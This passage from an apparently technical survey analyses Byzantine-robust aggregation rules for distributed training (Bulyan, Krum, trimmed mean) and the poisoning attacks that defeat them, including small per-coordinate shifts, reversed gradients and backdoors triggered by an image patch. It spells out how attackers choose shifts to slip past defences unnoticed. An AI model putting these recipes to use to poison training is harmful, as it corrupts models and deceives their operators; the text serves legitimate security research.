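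The argument does not depend on these runs. If Krum's condition held, a spike of 5.2·√d·σ would be at most 2.5 per cent of the gradient's length, so the step as a whole would still go downhill. But the spike could be about seven times as large as a typical entry of the MNIST gradient, so the attacker could still control the direction in which the attacked parameter moves. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave open how to calculate the harm that one wrong parameter can do.

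### How Bulyan works

Bulyan, the defence in the same paper, combines a rule that compares whole vectors with a check of each coordinate. It works with any (α, f)-Byzantine resilient base rule that relies on distances, such as Krum:

1. The server applies the base rule to the vectors it has received and moves the chosen vector into a selection set. If the base rule computes a new vector, the server moves the received vector closest to it.
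2. It repeats this with the remaining vectors until the selection set contains θ = n−2f vectors.
3. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the θ selected values.
4. It averages the β = θ−2f values closest to that median, and this average becomes the output in that coordinate.

Suppose one of seven workers is Byzantine, so θ is 5 and β is 3. If the selected values in some coordinate are 1.0, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3 and 50, the median is 2.0 and the three closest values are 1.6, 2.0 and 2.3. The output is their mean, about 1.97. Krum may well have selected the vector containing 50, but the average excludes that value.

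Bulyan requires n to be at least 4f+3. The selection set then has at least 2f+3 members, of which at most f are Byzantine, so honest values form a majority in every coordinate. This requirement means Bulyan tolerates fewer Byzantine workers than Krum. With 51 workers, Bulyan can handle 12 Byzantine ones, while Krum formally allows 24.

The requirement does not quite leave Krum the 2f+3 vectors it needs on every pass, though El Mhamdi and colleagues give this as a second reason for it. By the last pass, the server has removed n−2f−1 vectors, so only 2f+1 remain. Krum then scores each vector by its f−1 nearest neighbours, so f identical Byzantine vectors all score zero, the best possible score. The selection set still has an honest majority, because there are at most f Byzantine vectors in total. A later version by the same researchers stops after n−2f−2 selections, which leaves exactly 2f+3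 vectors for the last pass. Descriptions of Bulyan still differ on this point, and *FedGraM* (2025), for example, gives the original n−2f.

### Tests and cost

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan with Krum as its base rule, using 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers, the most Byzantine workers Bulyan allows in a total of 39. On MNIST, Bulyan reached the same accuracy as averaging only the honest vectors, even at the learning rate of 1 at which Krum and GeoMed failed. On CIFAR-10, with an initial learning rate of 0.25, the attack affected Krum and GeoMed but not Bulyan.

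These tests used the attack Bulyan was designed to stop, a spike in a single coordinate, which a median easily discards. El Mhamdi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the second stage and adapted to it. The results therefore show that Bulyan stops the attack they had found, but give little evidence about how it handles others.

Without attackers, Bulyan is noisier than plain averaging, mainly because it uses few values. In the 39-worker test it averages only three values per coordinate, but these are the middle three of 21, so their average is less noisy than that of three random values. If the noise follows a bell curve and the first stage hardly affects the distribution in any one coordinate, the output noise is roughly 0.27σ, against 0.16σ for the average of all 39 workers. El Mhamdi and colleagues measured accuracy after a fixed number of rounds and found that batches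 of 24 images on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10 were enough to keep the slowdown small.

Bulyan runs its base rule n−2f times, which could be slow, but with Krum as the base rule the server can compute all distances once and reuse them. The running time then grows like n²·d, the same as for Krum alone, compared with n·d for plain averaging.

Damaskinos and colleagues measured how much Bulyan slows training. They built it into TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework, and trained a network with 1.75 million parameters on 19 workers, with f set to 4 and no attack. Bulyan took 43 per cent longer than ordinary TensorFlow to reach half of the latter's final accuracy. Multi-Krum, the variant of Krum that averages several low-scoring vectors, took 19 per cent longer. Aggregation made up 52 per cent of the running time with Bulyan and 27 per cent with Multi-Krum. These shares fall for networks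 whose gradients take longer to compute, so the relative slowdown depends heavily on the model.

### The bound on each coordinate

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that every coordinate of Bulyan's output stays close to the honest values in that coordinate. The median lies between honest values because the selection set has an honest majority. Bulyan averages only the β values closest to the median, so at least 2f selected values are at least as far from the median as any value it averages. At most f of these are Byzantine, so at least f are honest. Each averaged value is therefore no further from the median than some honest value.

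The published proof differs slightly in that it relies on each averaged value lying between two honest values, which is not always true. Suppose the selected honest values are −5, −4, 0 and 0.1 and the Byzantine value is 3.9. The median is 0, and the three values closest to it are 0, 0.1 and 3.9, so the output is about 1.33, which is higher than any of the selected honest values. But the Byzantine value is closer to the median than the honest value −4 is, so the bound still holds with a larger constant. That constant does not depend on d, but it does depend on the number of workers, because the most extreme honest value lies further out when there are more of them.

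A second result in the paper, that Bulyan inherits the base rule's angle α, has a similar weakness. Its proof treats the output as an average of β whole vectors, but Bulyan can use different vectors for different coordinates. Allowing for this raises the bound on the typical distance from the true gradient by a factor of up to √(θ/β), which is 3 when 12 of 51 workers are Byzantine.

### Multi-Bulyan

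El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, turned the coordinate bound into a definition. A rule has weak Byzantine resilience if training converges to a point with zero gradient. It has strong resilience if each coordinate of its output is also within a distance of order 1/√d of the same coordinate in some honest vector. Strong resilience is meant to keep training away from bad minima, but its formal condition only limits the distance in a single round. The paper does not prove that a strongly resilient rule produces a good model.

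They also proposed Multi-Bulyan, which uses more of the honest workers' vectors. In each pass, the server runs Multi-Krum to get a winner and an average of the best-scoring vectors, then removes only the winner from the pool. After the last pass, for each coordinate, the server takes the median of the winners and computes the mean of the β pass averages closest to that median.

When no workers are Byzantine, Multi-Bulyan's speed, counted in training steps, is (n−2f−2)/n of that of plain averaging by the paper's formula. For 51 workers this is 92 per cent with f set to 1 and 49 per cent with f set to 12. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with 11 workers, f set to 2 and no attack. Multi-Bulyan reached almost the same accuracy as averaging, while the coordinate-wise median did visibly worse. With ten million parameters, their implementation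 was also faster than the median in PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, for up to 15 workers.

They did not test Multi-Bulyan under attack, and their proof of strong resilience has a gap. It reuses Bulyan's bound, which relies on most of the selected values being honest. In Multi-Bulyan, a Byzantine vector that scores well but never ranks first stays in the pool, so it can enter the average from nearly every pass. The averages then share its error, and choosing those closest to the median does not remove it. Suppose one of 51 workers is Byzantine, f is set to 1, and the model has a million parameters. A spike of about 1,000σ keeps the Byzantine vector's score close to the honest ones, and an omniscient attacker can fine-tune the spike so that the vector scores well without ranking first. Each average includes at most 48 vectors, so the spike shifts it by more than 20σ. That shift grows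 like √d, which the definition of strong resilience was meant to exclude.

### What remains possible under Bulyan's bound

Bulyan itself does not have this problem, but its bound is easy to misread. El Mhamdi and colleagues state it as the total noise of an honest vector divided by √d, which they shorten to O(1/√d). This looks as if larger models left the attacker less room in each coordinate. But the total noise is √d·σ, so dividing it by √d just gives σ, the ordinary standard deviation in one coordinate. (The division assumes equal noise in all coordinates. If some are noisier, the attacker has more room there and less elsewhere.)

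In a model with a million parameters, an attacker could move a single parameter by 1,000σ or more against Krum or Brute. Bulyan reduces this to a few σ.

However, the bound applies to each coordinate separately, so an attacker can still shift all of them at once. Shifting each of a million coordinates by σ gives an error vector as long as the largest single-coordinate spike that gets past Brute. The bound therefore forces the attacker to spread the error across coordinates but hardly limits its total length.

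*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) calls an aggregation rule weak if the attacker's largest possible total bias can grow with √d, and strong if it cannot. A guarantee of σ per coordinate is weak in this sense, even though it counts as strong resilience under the 2019 definition. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) showed that an attacker can get past Bulyan by making small shifts in many coordinates, within the bias that Bulyan still allows.

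## The "a little is enough" attack: small shifts in every coordinate

Bulyan and the rules before it treat distance from the other workers as the mark of an attack. In *A Little Is Enough*, Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg dispute the assumption behind this, that an attacker has to send values far from the honest ones to do harm. Their attack moves every parameter a little. All Byzantine workers send the same vector, whose value for parameter j is

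μⱼ + z · σⱼ

Here μⱼ is the mean of the honest workers' values for that parameter, σⱼ is their standard deviation, and z is a number the attacker chooses. In the main experiments z is 1 or 1.5.

A shift of this size does damage because the attacker pushes each parameter in the same direction every round, so the shifts accumulate. A typical honest value is also about σ away from the mean, but an honest worker's errors change sign from round to round and largely cancel. This is why Krum can still train a model when nobody attacks, even though it uses only one such noisy update per round.

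As in the 2018 attack, the attacker doesn't need to see the honest updates if all workers draw on the same data, because it can estimate μ and σ from its own workers' results. With 12 such workers and bell-curve noise, the estimated mean is off by about 0.29σ in a typical coordinate and the estimated σ by about 21 per cent. The attacker also doesn't need to know which aggregation rule the server uses, since Baruch and colleagues used the same kind of vector against every rule they tested.

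### How far the attacker can shift a value

Baruch and colleagues derive the permitted z from the version of the trimmed mean used in Bulyan's second stage, which averages the n−2f values closest to the median in each coordinate. If the shifted value is the median, the rule always includes it.

The Byzantine workers are a minority, so they can set the median only if some honest workers' values lie even further out on the same side. The number of honest workers they need is

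s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

where the brackets mean rounding down. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) points out a side effect: these s honest workers are now further from the mean than the Byzantine ones, so a defence is more likely to mistake them for attackers.

In the paper's example, 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine. A majority is 26, so s is 2. Baruch and colleagues then look for the largest z at which a share s/n of a bell curve still lies beyond z standard deviations:

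Φ(z) < (n − s)/n

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Here the right-hand side is 48/50, or 0.96, and a table of the normal distribution gives z = 1.75.

This formula, from the preprint, applies the share to all 50 workers, but only the 26 honest ones can supply the two outlying values. The conference version uses (n−f−s)/(n−f) instead, according to the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019). In the same example, this gives 24/26 and lowers z to 1.43. *FedGEMS* (2021) uses the preprint formula, while *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) uses the conference one.

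The conference formula gives the right count, though even its z makes s only the expected number of outlying honest workers. At z = 1.43, the probability that at least two of the 26 honest values lie beyond the shifted one is about 60 per cent. At z = 1.75 it is 28 per cent, which is not the high probability that the preprint claims. Having too few outlying values weakens the attack only slightly, however. If only one honest value lies further out, the median falls halfway between the shifted value and the next honest value below it.

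The permitted shift depends heavily on the number of Byzantine workers:

| Setting | Workers | Byzantine | s | z, preprint formula | z, conference formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example in the paper | 50 | 24 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| MNIST test in the paper | 51 | 12 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| The 27 updates that Bulyan keeps in that test | 27 | 12 | 2 | 1.45 | 1.11 |
| Small group of workers | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

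Baruch and colleagues justify their choice of z with the first row, saying they kept it at or below 1.5 to leave room for errors in estimating μ and σ. But their experiments had at most 12 Byzantine workers among 51, and for that case their formula gives a maximum z of only 0.6. The choice fits Bulyan better. If all 12 Byzantine vectors pass its first stage, they make up 44 per cent of the selected updates, and the preprint formula gives 1.45.

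The larger shifts can still work against the trimmed mean, because a value doesn't have to be the median to affect the result. Suppose ten of 51 workers send μ + σ and the honest noise follows a bell curve. The median is then about 0.31σ above μ. The trimmed mean averages the 31 values closest to the median, which usually include all ten Byzantine values.

With few workers, the formula is useless for predicting what an attacker can do. If two of ten workers are Byzantine, the conference version allows no shift. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that a z computed from the number of clients had no effect in a cross-silo setting, where the workers are typically a handful of organizations. It instead sets z by hand to slightly more than 1.

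### Why Krum selects the shifted vector

Baruch and colleagues argue only informally that the attack should also defeat Krum. In a model with many parameters, even the best honest worker has some values far from the mean, so a vector that is slightly off everywhere can be closer to the others overall. They confirm in experiments that Krum selects such a vector. The distances from the earlier sections make the argument exact.

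Assume equal, independent bell-curve noise in all d coordinates. The squared distance between two honest vectors is then about 2dσ², as before. The Byzantine vector has no noise of its own if the attacker knows the true mean, only the shift. Its squared distance to an honest vector is therefore

dσ² + z²·dσ² = (1 + z²)·dσ²

If z is below 1, the Byzantine vector is closer to every honest vector than the honest vectors are to one another. Krum would then favor it even if only one worker sent it.

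Krum selects a Byzantine vector even more easily when there are several identical copies of it. As *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) notes, when the Byzantine vectors lie close together, each needs only n−2f−1 honest vectors nearby. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, Krum sums the squared distances to 37 neighbours. For a Byzantine vector, 11 of these are copies at distance zero and 26 are honest, so its score is 26·(1+z²)·dσ². If z is above 1, an honest vector's 37 nearest neighbours are all honest and its score is 37·2dσ², or 74dσ². If z is below 1, its nearest neighbours include the 12 Byzantine vectors, which lowers its score to (12·(1+z²) + 50)·dσ².

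| Shift z | Score of a Byzantine vector, in units of dσ² | Score of an honest vector | Krum selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27.0 | 62.5 | Byzantine |
| 1.0 | 52.0 | 74.0 | Byzantine |
| 1.36 | 74.1 | 74.0 | Nearly a tie |
| 1.5 | 84.5 | 74.0 | Honest |

In general, Krum selects the Byzantine vector as long as

z < √( (n−3)/(n−2f−1) )

This limit is √f when n = 2f+3, the smallest number of workers Krum allows. The limit is the same for the spike in a single coordinate, because Krum measures only total distance. If the attacker estimates the mean from 12 workers of its own, the estimation error adds dσ²/12 to each squared distance, which lowers the limit only from 1.36 to 1.33.

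The calculation agrees with the results of the untargeted attack on Krum for CIFAR-10, where z was 1. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, the limit is about 1.26, so Krum should select the Byzantine vector nearly every time. With 5 per cent (two or three workers), the limit is only 1.02 to 1.04 if the server sets f to that number. The scores are then so close that in many rounds chance determines which vector Krum selects. Baruch and colleagues found that accuracy still fell by 33 per cent, half the drop with a fifth of the workers Byzantine.

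The limit of 1.36 does not agree with the MNIST test. Baruch and colleagues used a z of 1.5, yet they report that Krum selected the Byzantine vector and did worst of all the rules. Real updates must therefore differ from the idealized ones in some way that affects Krum's selection. Unequal noise across parameters does not explain the result, because the attacker scales each shift to that parameter's σ and the ratio of the distances stays the same.

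Correlated noise could explain why Krum would choose a Byzantine update. In a neural network, one unusual batch of images can move many parameters together, so honest workers may differ from one another mainly along a few directions. Suppose that a fifth of the total noise variance lies along the direction of the attacker's shift. Some honest workers are then displaced the same way as the Byzantine vector, and its score depends only on the 26 honest workers closest to it. By a rough estimate, its score at z = 1.5 is about equal to the best honest score. If the shared noise lies along other directions, Krum is less likely to choose the Byzantine vector, because an honest worker near the center gets a much lower score than the rest. Baruch and colleagues report neither the distances between updates nor how often Krum chose a Byzantine one, so their results don't show which case applied.

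Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly and removes one vector each time, which helps the attacker. At z = 1, the Byzantine vectors are the first to enter the selection set. At z = 1.5, under the idealized noise, the first nine passes select honest vectors. With 42 vectors left, the limit on z has risen to 1.51, and the tenth pass selects a Byzantine vector. In total, about seven of the 27 selected vectors are Byzantine. Bulyan's second stage was meant to catch large values in single coordinates, but the Byzantine vectors have no unusual values in any coordinate.

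### How much accuracy the models lost

Baruch and colleagues trained the two networks that El Mhamdi and colleagues had used to test Bulyan. They divided the training data among 51 workers, at most 12 of them Byzantine.

They first measured how much a given shift would harm the model if it reached it in full, by shifting every worker's update and having the server take the plain average.

| Shift z | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
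|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy | 96.1% | 89.0% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 59.6% | 28.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

Guessing would give about 10 per cent accuracy on either task. A shift of half a standard deviation cuts the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by more than half, while the MNIST model still works at three times that shift. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the tasks. On MNIST the workers' updates soon point in similar directions, so σ is small and the attacker can make only small changes, whereas on CIFAR-10 the updates vary more. The figures are the best accuracy reached at any point in training, so they may understate the damage to the final model.

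In the comparison of defences on CIFAR-10, about ten of the 51 workers were Byzantine and z was 1. The losses below are drops in accuracy from the 59.6 per cent the model reached without an attack. The second column shows roughly how far each rule's output moves, assuming bell-curve noise that is independent across coordinates.

| Rule | Estimated shift of the output | Relative loss of accuracy | Accuracy this implies |
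|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.0σ | 66% | 20% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 52% | 29% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | 33% |
| Plain average | 0.2σ | 28% | 43% |

The estimates rank the rules correctly. Krum's accuracy of 20 per cent is also nearly the same as in the first test when all workers shifted by 1σ, as expected if Krum output the Byzantine vector in almost every round. Bulyan and the trimmed mean did somewhat better than their estimated shifts suggest.

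Plain averaging, which has no built-in defence, therefore resisted this attack best. It scales the shift by the attackers' share of the workers, so if a fifth of the workers move by 1σ, the result moves by 0.2σ. The robust rules undo this dilution because they discard honest information. The trimmed mean discards values far from a median that the attacker has already moved, and most of these are honest values on the opposite side. Krum keeps only one vector, so when it selects a malicious one, a fifth of the workers determine the whole update.

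The MNIST test, with 12 Byzantine workers and z = 1.5, produced the same order. Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and the trimmed mean, and averaging again did best, even though its shift of about 0.35σ is slightly larger than the estimated 0.3σ for the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean shifts less here because the Byzantine values lie at the edge of what the rule keeps. The size of the average shift in one round evidently doesn't explain the whole result.

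A server cannot respond by going back to averaging, because one Byzantine worker can defeat an average with a single huge value. Baruch and colleagues add that an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule could have one Byzantine worker send the huge value, in case the server averages, and the others send the small shift, in case it doesn't. The small shift also reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than a quarter when the server used plain averaging.

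Baruch and colleagues also varied the share of Byzantine workers on CIFAR-10, up to Bulyan's limit of a quarter. The damage grew with the share, and 10 per cent was enough to reduce accuracy seriously under all three robust rules. In the abstract of the conference version, *A Little Is Enough*, they state that colluders making up less than 25 per cent of workers can halve accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a 100-class version of CIFAR-10). For MNIST, this effect is far larger than in the preprint, where shifting every worker by 1.5σ reduced accuracy by only a fifth.

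### Backdoors within an even smaller range

To plant a backdoor, the attacker sends a vector that trains the model to make a particular mistake but keeps each parameter within z standard deviations of the honest mean. Here z can be much smaller than in an untargeted attack, and Baruch and colleagues used z = 0.2 with 12 Byzantine workers among 51. At that distance, Krum's score for a Byzantine vector is less than half that of an honest one, so the server would select a Byzantine vector almost every time.

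In the first test, the attacker tried to make the model mislabel one chosen image. The model did so more than 95 per cent of the time during training. Accuracy on MNIST fell by less than one percentage point under every rule. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 59.6 per cent to 57.9 with the trimmed mean, 54.4 with Krum and 54.2 with Bulyan.

In the second, more ambitious test, the attacker tried to make the model give the same wrong label to any image with a bright square in its corner.

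| Measure | No attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Krum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy on ordinary images | 96.1% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images | 59.6% | 59.1% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 51.9% |
| MNIST, images with the square given the attacker's label | – | 36.9% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, images with the square given the attacker's label | – | 7.3% | 80.7% | 95.1% | 84.3% |

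With ten classes, a model without a backdoor would give about one image in ten the attacker's label anyway, so on CIFAR-10 the attack had no effect on the plain average. The three robust rules let the backdoor through in most cases. On MNIST, ordinary accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, so an operator would have little reason to suspect an attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by as much as 7.7 points, which an operator could notice only with a clean run for comparison. Baruch and colleagues think this drop would not raise suspicion in someone who is training on a new task and does not know what accuracy to expect.

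Averaging was safe here only because the attack's shifts were so small. In another MNIST test, with a range of 1σ and more emphasis on the backdoor, the model trained with plain averaging gave the attacker's label to every image with the square. It still classified 95.6 per cent of ordinary images correctly, more than the models trained with the robust rules. Which rule suffers most from a backdoor therefore depends on the attacker's choice of z, which an operator cannot know in advance.

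### What the experiments leave open

The attack is consistent with the convergence theorem for Krum. With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the theorem requires the total noise √d·σ to stay below 4.3 per cent of the gradient's length. Under idealized noise, the largest shift Krum would select is 1.36·√d·σ, which would then be less than 6 per cent of the gradient's length, so each step would still go downhill. When the attack holds a model at 20 per cent accuracy, the noise must be too large for the theorem to apply.

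In the reviews published by NeurIPS, one reviewer asks whether it isn't a tautology that defences fail outside their own assumptions, and regrets that the paper has so little on the variance of honest updates. The objection is fair as a criticism of the theorem. But an operator needs to know whether an ordinary training run meets the assumptions, and these experiments are good evidence that runs of this kind do not.

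A second reviewer objects to the claim that the attack defeats all existing defences. Baruch and colleagues did not test DRACO, a 2018 defence that has workers compute redundant gradients and makes no assumption about how Byzantine values are distributed. Small shifts give an attacker no obvious advantage against a server that can compare repeated calculations, though the repetition takes extra computing time.

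A third reviewer notes that the evaluation does not state whether the 12 Byzantine workers saw the honest updates, and asks how many workers make a representative sample. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) partly addresses this with a test in which a fifth of the participants were Byzantine and estimated the mean and spread from their own updates. Under this attack, a model trained with Krum reached 58.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.3 per cent for the paper's own method, which keeps a long-term record of each participant's reliability.

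The networks were small even for 2019, and an accuracy of 59.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 is low. A weak model may be easier to disrupt than a good one. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) repeated the attack with a setup that reaches 91.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 68.0 per cent on CIFAR-100 when only honest workers contribute. With four Byzantine workers among ten, it caps the shift at 0.3σ, less than either version of the formula gives, and still ranks the attack as the hardest from earlier work. The defence it proposes recovered full accuracy, both in this setting and with 24 Byzantine workers among 50, so the attack does not defeat every aggregation method.

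In other tests the attack still harms the older rules, though the effect varies widely. In *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024), with 30 per cent Byzantine workers and z = 1.5, the trimmed mean and Krum lost considerable accuracy on MNIST after the early rounds. *XFED* (2026) compares eight attacks across several data sets and models. In eight of these settings, the small-shift attack reduced accuracy by 3 to 39 percentage points under the trimmed mean and by 2 to 22 under Multi-Krum. At least one other attack did more damage to the trimmed mean in each of the eight settings. The small shift is no longer the strongest attack, but researchers still use it as a standard test. It is one of four attacks in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026).

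In all the original experiments, the workers had data from the same distribution. Baruch and colleagues chose this as the harder case for an attacker, because honest updates then agree most closely and a malicious update can differ least without being detected. If workers hold different kinds of data, σ is larger and the same z allows a larger shift. But the attacker's own data may then be a poor guide to the honest workers' updates, which would partly remove the advantage of not having to see them.

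## Attacks that reverse the update or are optimized against a known defence

An attacker who shifts every parameter by a fraction of σ ignores the direction in which training is moving. Using that direction allows an attacker to do damage with a vector that lies even closer to the true gradient. In *Fall of Empires*, Cong Xie, Sanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta have every Byzantine worker send

−c · (average of the honest vectors)

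where c is a positive number the attacker chooses. They call this inner product manipulation, because the attacker wants the inner (scalar) product of the server's output and the true gradient to be negative. The model then moves uphill and its error rises.

Plain averaging survives this attack if c is small. When f of n workers send the reversed vector, the average of all n is

(1 − (f/n)·(1 + c)) · (average of the honest vectors)

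*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) points out that the average keeps its direction as long as c is below n/f − 1. With 12 Byzantine workers among 25, the limit is 1.08. At c = 0.1 the average shrinks to 47 per cent of its honest length, so training slows down but continues. At c = 10 the average points backwards and is more than four times as long as the honest one. The attacker therefore needs a large vector to defeat averaging. A robust rule would discard that vector but let through a small one, which hardly disturbs an average.

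### Why closeness to the gradient does not ensure descent

Let g be the true gradient and g + e the server's output, where the error e has length at most R. Then

⟨g + e, g⟩ ≥ ‖g‖ · (‖g‖ − R)

so the bound ensures a downhill step only if R is smaller than the length of g. Suppose g has length 1 and the noise in an honest worker's vector has length 10. A typical honest vector lies about 10 away from g. The vector −0.1·g lies only 1.1 away, yet it points in exactly the wrong direction.

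Like the failure of Krum's noise condition, this situation usually arises near a minimum, even if training starts well. In a simple bowl-shaped problem, each reversed step moves the parameters away from the minimum, which makes the gradient larger until the rule works again. The attack therefore need not make the model diverge, but the attacker can hold the model at that distance for as long as the attack lasts.

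Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, require the noise condition only at points where the gradient is longer than some threshold τ. They prove that after T rounds, the smallest expected squared gradient norm is at most the larger of τ² and a term that shrinks like ln T/√T. This bound applies only to the best round, and training may move away from that point afterwards. With privacy noise, τ² must also grow at least in proportion to d.

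Xie and colleagues conclude that the definition of Byzantine tolerance needs revision and propose requiring the expected output to have a non-negative scalar product with g. Their criticism applies to guarantees that only limit the distance, such as those for the median. It applies less to Krum, whose guarantee already requires a positive scalar product but has a weak noise condition. Their own definition is also weak, since a rule that always outputs zero would satisfy it.

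### Conditions for the median and Krum

Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1. When honest workers outnumber Byzantine workers by only one, the Byzantine workers can make the median equal the lowest or highest honest value by all sending values beyond it.

For this case, n = 2f+1, *Fall of Empires* shows that the attacker can cause the median to point uphill on average if every entry of g is smaller than σ/√(n−f−1). With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, this threshold is 0.29σ.

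The theorem needs a further assumption about the noise, because its proof uses an inequality that holds for the spread of the values actually drawn, which can be far below σ. Suppose each honest value is 1,001 with probability 1 in 10,000 and 1 otherwise. The mean of 1.1 meets the theorem's condition, but every honest value is positive, so no minority can push the median below zero. With bell-curve noise, however, the attacker can reverse much larger entries than the theorem states. The smallest of 13 honest values lies 1.67σ below the mean on average, so the attack can reverse any entry smaller in magnitude than that.

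For Krum, Xie and colleagues take n = 2f+3 and assume that each honest vector's distance from the honest average is at most the length of that average. They also assume that any two honest vectors are at least c times that length apart. Under these assumptions, Krum provably selects the reversed vector if the number of honest workers exceeds 2(c+2)²/c² + 2, which is 20 for c = 1 and 884 for c = 0.1. As with the single-coordinate spike, only two honest vectors add to a Byzantine copy's score, while an honest worker's score grows with the number of workers.

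Krum is much easier to defeat in practice. In the paper's small example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine workers send −0.1. Each Byzantine value has a score of 0.0244, lower than the best honest score of 0.0304, so Krum outputs −0.1.

The distance calculation from the previous section gives a general estimate. The reversed vector lies (1+c)·‖g‖ from the true gradient. With equal, independent noise, 25 workers and 11 of them Byzantine, Krum selects it if

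(1 + c) · ‖g‖ < 3.3 · √d · σ

The attack works only if the noise is at least 33 per cent of the gradient's length for c = 0.1, 60 per cent for c = 1, and 330 per cent for c = 10, so a smaller multiple works earlier in training. Krum's convergence theorem applies here only when the noise is below 1.7 per cent. Between 1.7 and about 30 per cent, Krum has no guarantee, but by this estimate it would reject the reversed vector.

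### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Xie and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using 25 workers with batches of 50 images. They began the attack after training had made some progress, at the 100th epoch in one example, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Rule | Byzantine workers | Multiples c | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12 | 0.1 and 10 | Training fails |
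| Median | 12 | 0 | Training stalls |
| Median | 12 | −10 | Training succeeds |
| Krum | 11 | 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | Training fails |
| Krum | 11 | 10 | Training succeeds |

The median of 25 values is the 13th in order. If 12 of them are identical Byzantine values, the median equals the Byzantine value whenever honest values lie on both sides of it. This happens in nearly every coordinate when the noise is much larger than the gradient. The server therefore outputs almost exactly what the attacker sends, which explains the results for the median. At c = 0.1 the model climbs at a tenth of its normal speed, and at c = 0 it does not move. At c = −10 the attacker exaggerates the true gradient, which helps training.

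Under the idealized estimate, Krum's success at c = 10 and failure at c = 1 suggest that the noise was 0.6 to 3.3 times as long as the gradient for most of the attack, far outside the range that Krum's theorem covers. The theorem in *Fall of Empires* does not cover these runs either, because they had only 14 honest workers.

In these tests, the attacker controlled nearly half the workers and could see every honest update. With fewer Byzantine workers, the median is less likely to match the value they submit, and Krum's limit falls. When 20 per cent of workers are Byzantine, the factor of 3.3 drops to about 1.2, so Krum selects a reversed vector, even a very short one, only once the noise is almost as long as the gradient.

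### Fitting the attack to the server's rule

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Minghong Fang, Xiaoyu Cao, Jinyuan Jia and Neil Gong turn the choice of Byzantine vectors into an optimization problem. For each parameter j, let sⱼ be +1 if the parameter would increase in this round without an attack and −1 if it would decrease. The attacker maximizes

Σⱼ sⱼ · (wⱼ − w′ⱼ)

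where w is the model the server would have computed and w′ the model it computes under attack. Each parameter contributes according to how far the attack moves it against its own direction.

To attack Krum, one Byzantine worker sends the current model minus λ·s. The attacker starts with a large λ and halves it until Krum selects this vector. The other Byzantine workers send vectors within 0.01 of it, which helps Krum select it without all of them sending identical vectors. An attacker who sees only its own workers' data estimates s from their honest updates and simulates Krum's selection on those updates.

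The attacker doesn't need a search to defeat the trimmed mean or the median. If a parameter would decrease, the Byzantine workers send values above the largest honest one, and if it would increase, they send values below the smallest. The attack succeeds even though the trimmed mean discards all these values. With 20 Byzantine workers among 100, the server drops the 20 highest values, which are Byzantine, and the 20 lowest, which are honest. It then averages the upper 60 of the 80 honest values, which gives a result 0.42σ too high if the noise is Gaussian. The median moves by about 0.32σ. More extreme values would not increase either shift, so the attacker stays near the honest extremes only to avoid looking like an outlier. Without access to the honest updates, it sends values three to four estimated standard deviations from the mean.

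Fang and colleagues tested this with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, and data that differed moderately between workers. Each cell below gives three error rates for a neural network, in order: without an attack, with an attacker who sees only its own workers, and with an attacker who sees everything. CH-MNIST consists of tissue images in eight classes.

| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CH-MNIST |
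|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11 / 75 / 77% | 16 / 90 / 91% | 29 / 73 / 81% |
| Trimmed mean | 6 / 14 / 23% | 10 / 26 / 28% | 17 / 69 / 69% |
| Median | 6 / 28 / 32% | 9 / 21 / 29% | 17 / 57 / 63% |

These attacks damage Krum most, as the small shift does. An attacker gains less from seeing the honest updates than one might expect. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, an attacker with only its own data correctly guessed the direction of 76 per cent of the parameters. Submitting values drawn at random from the distribution of honest updates did little harm in most cases.

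The direction of an attack matters a great deal against the coordinate-wise rules. In another MNIST test, using logistic regression, Fang and colleagues compared their directed objective with one that only maximizes the distance between w and w′. The distance objective left the trimmed mean's error at 10 per cent, while the directed objective raised it to 52 per cent. The median's error was 12 per cent with the distance objective and 29 per cent with the directed one. Krum failed under both, with errors of 87 and 80 per cent respectively.

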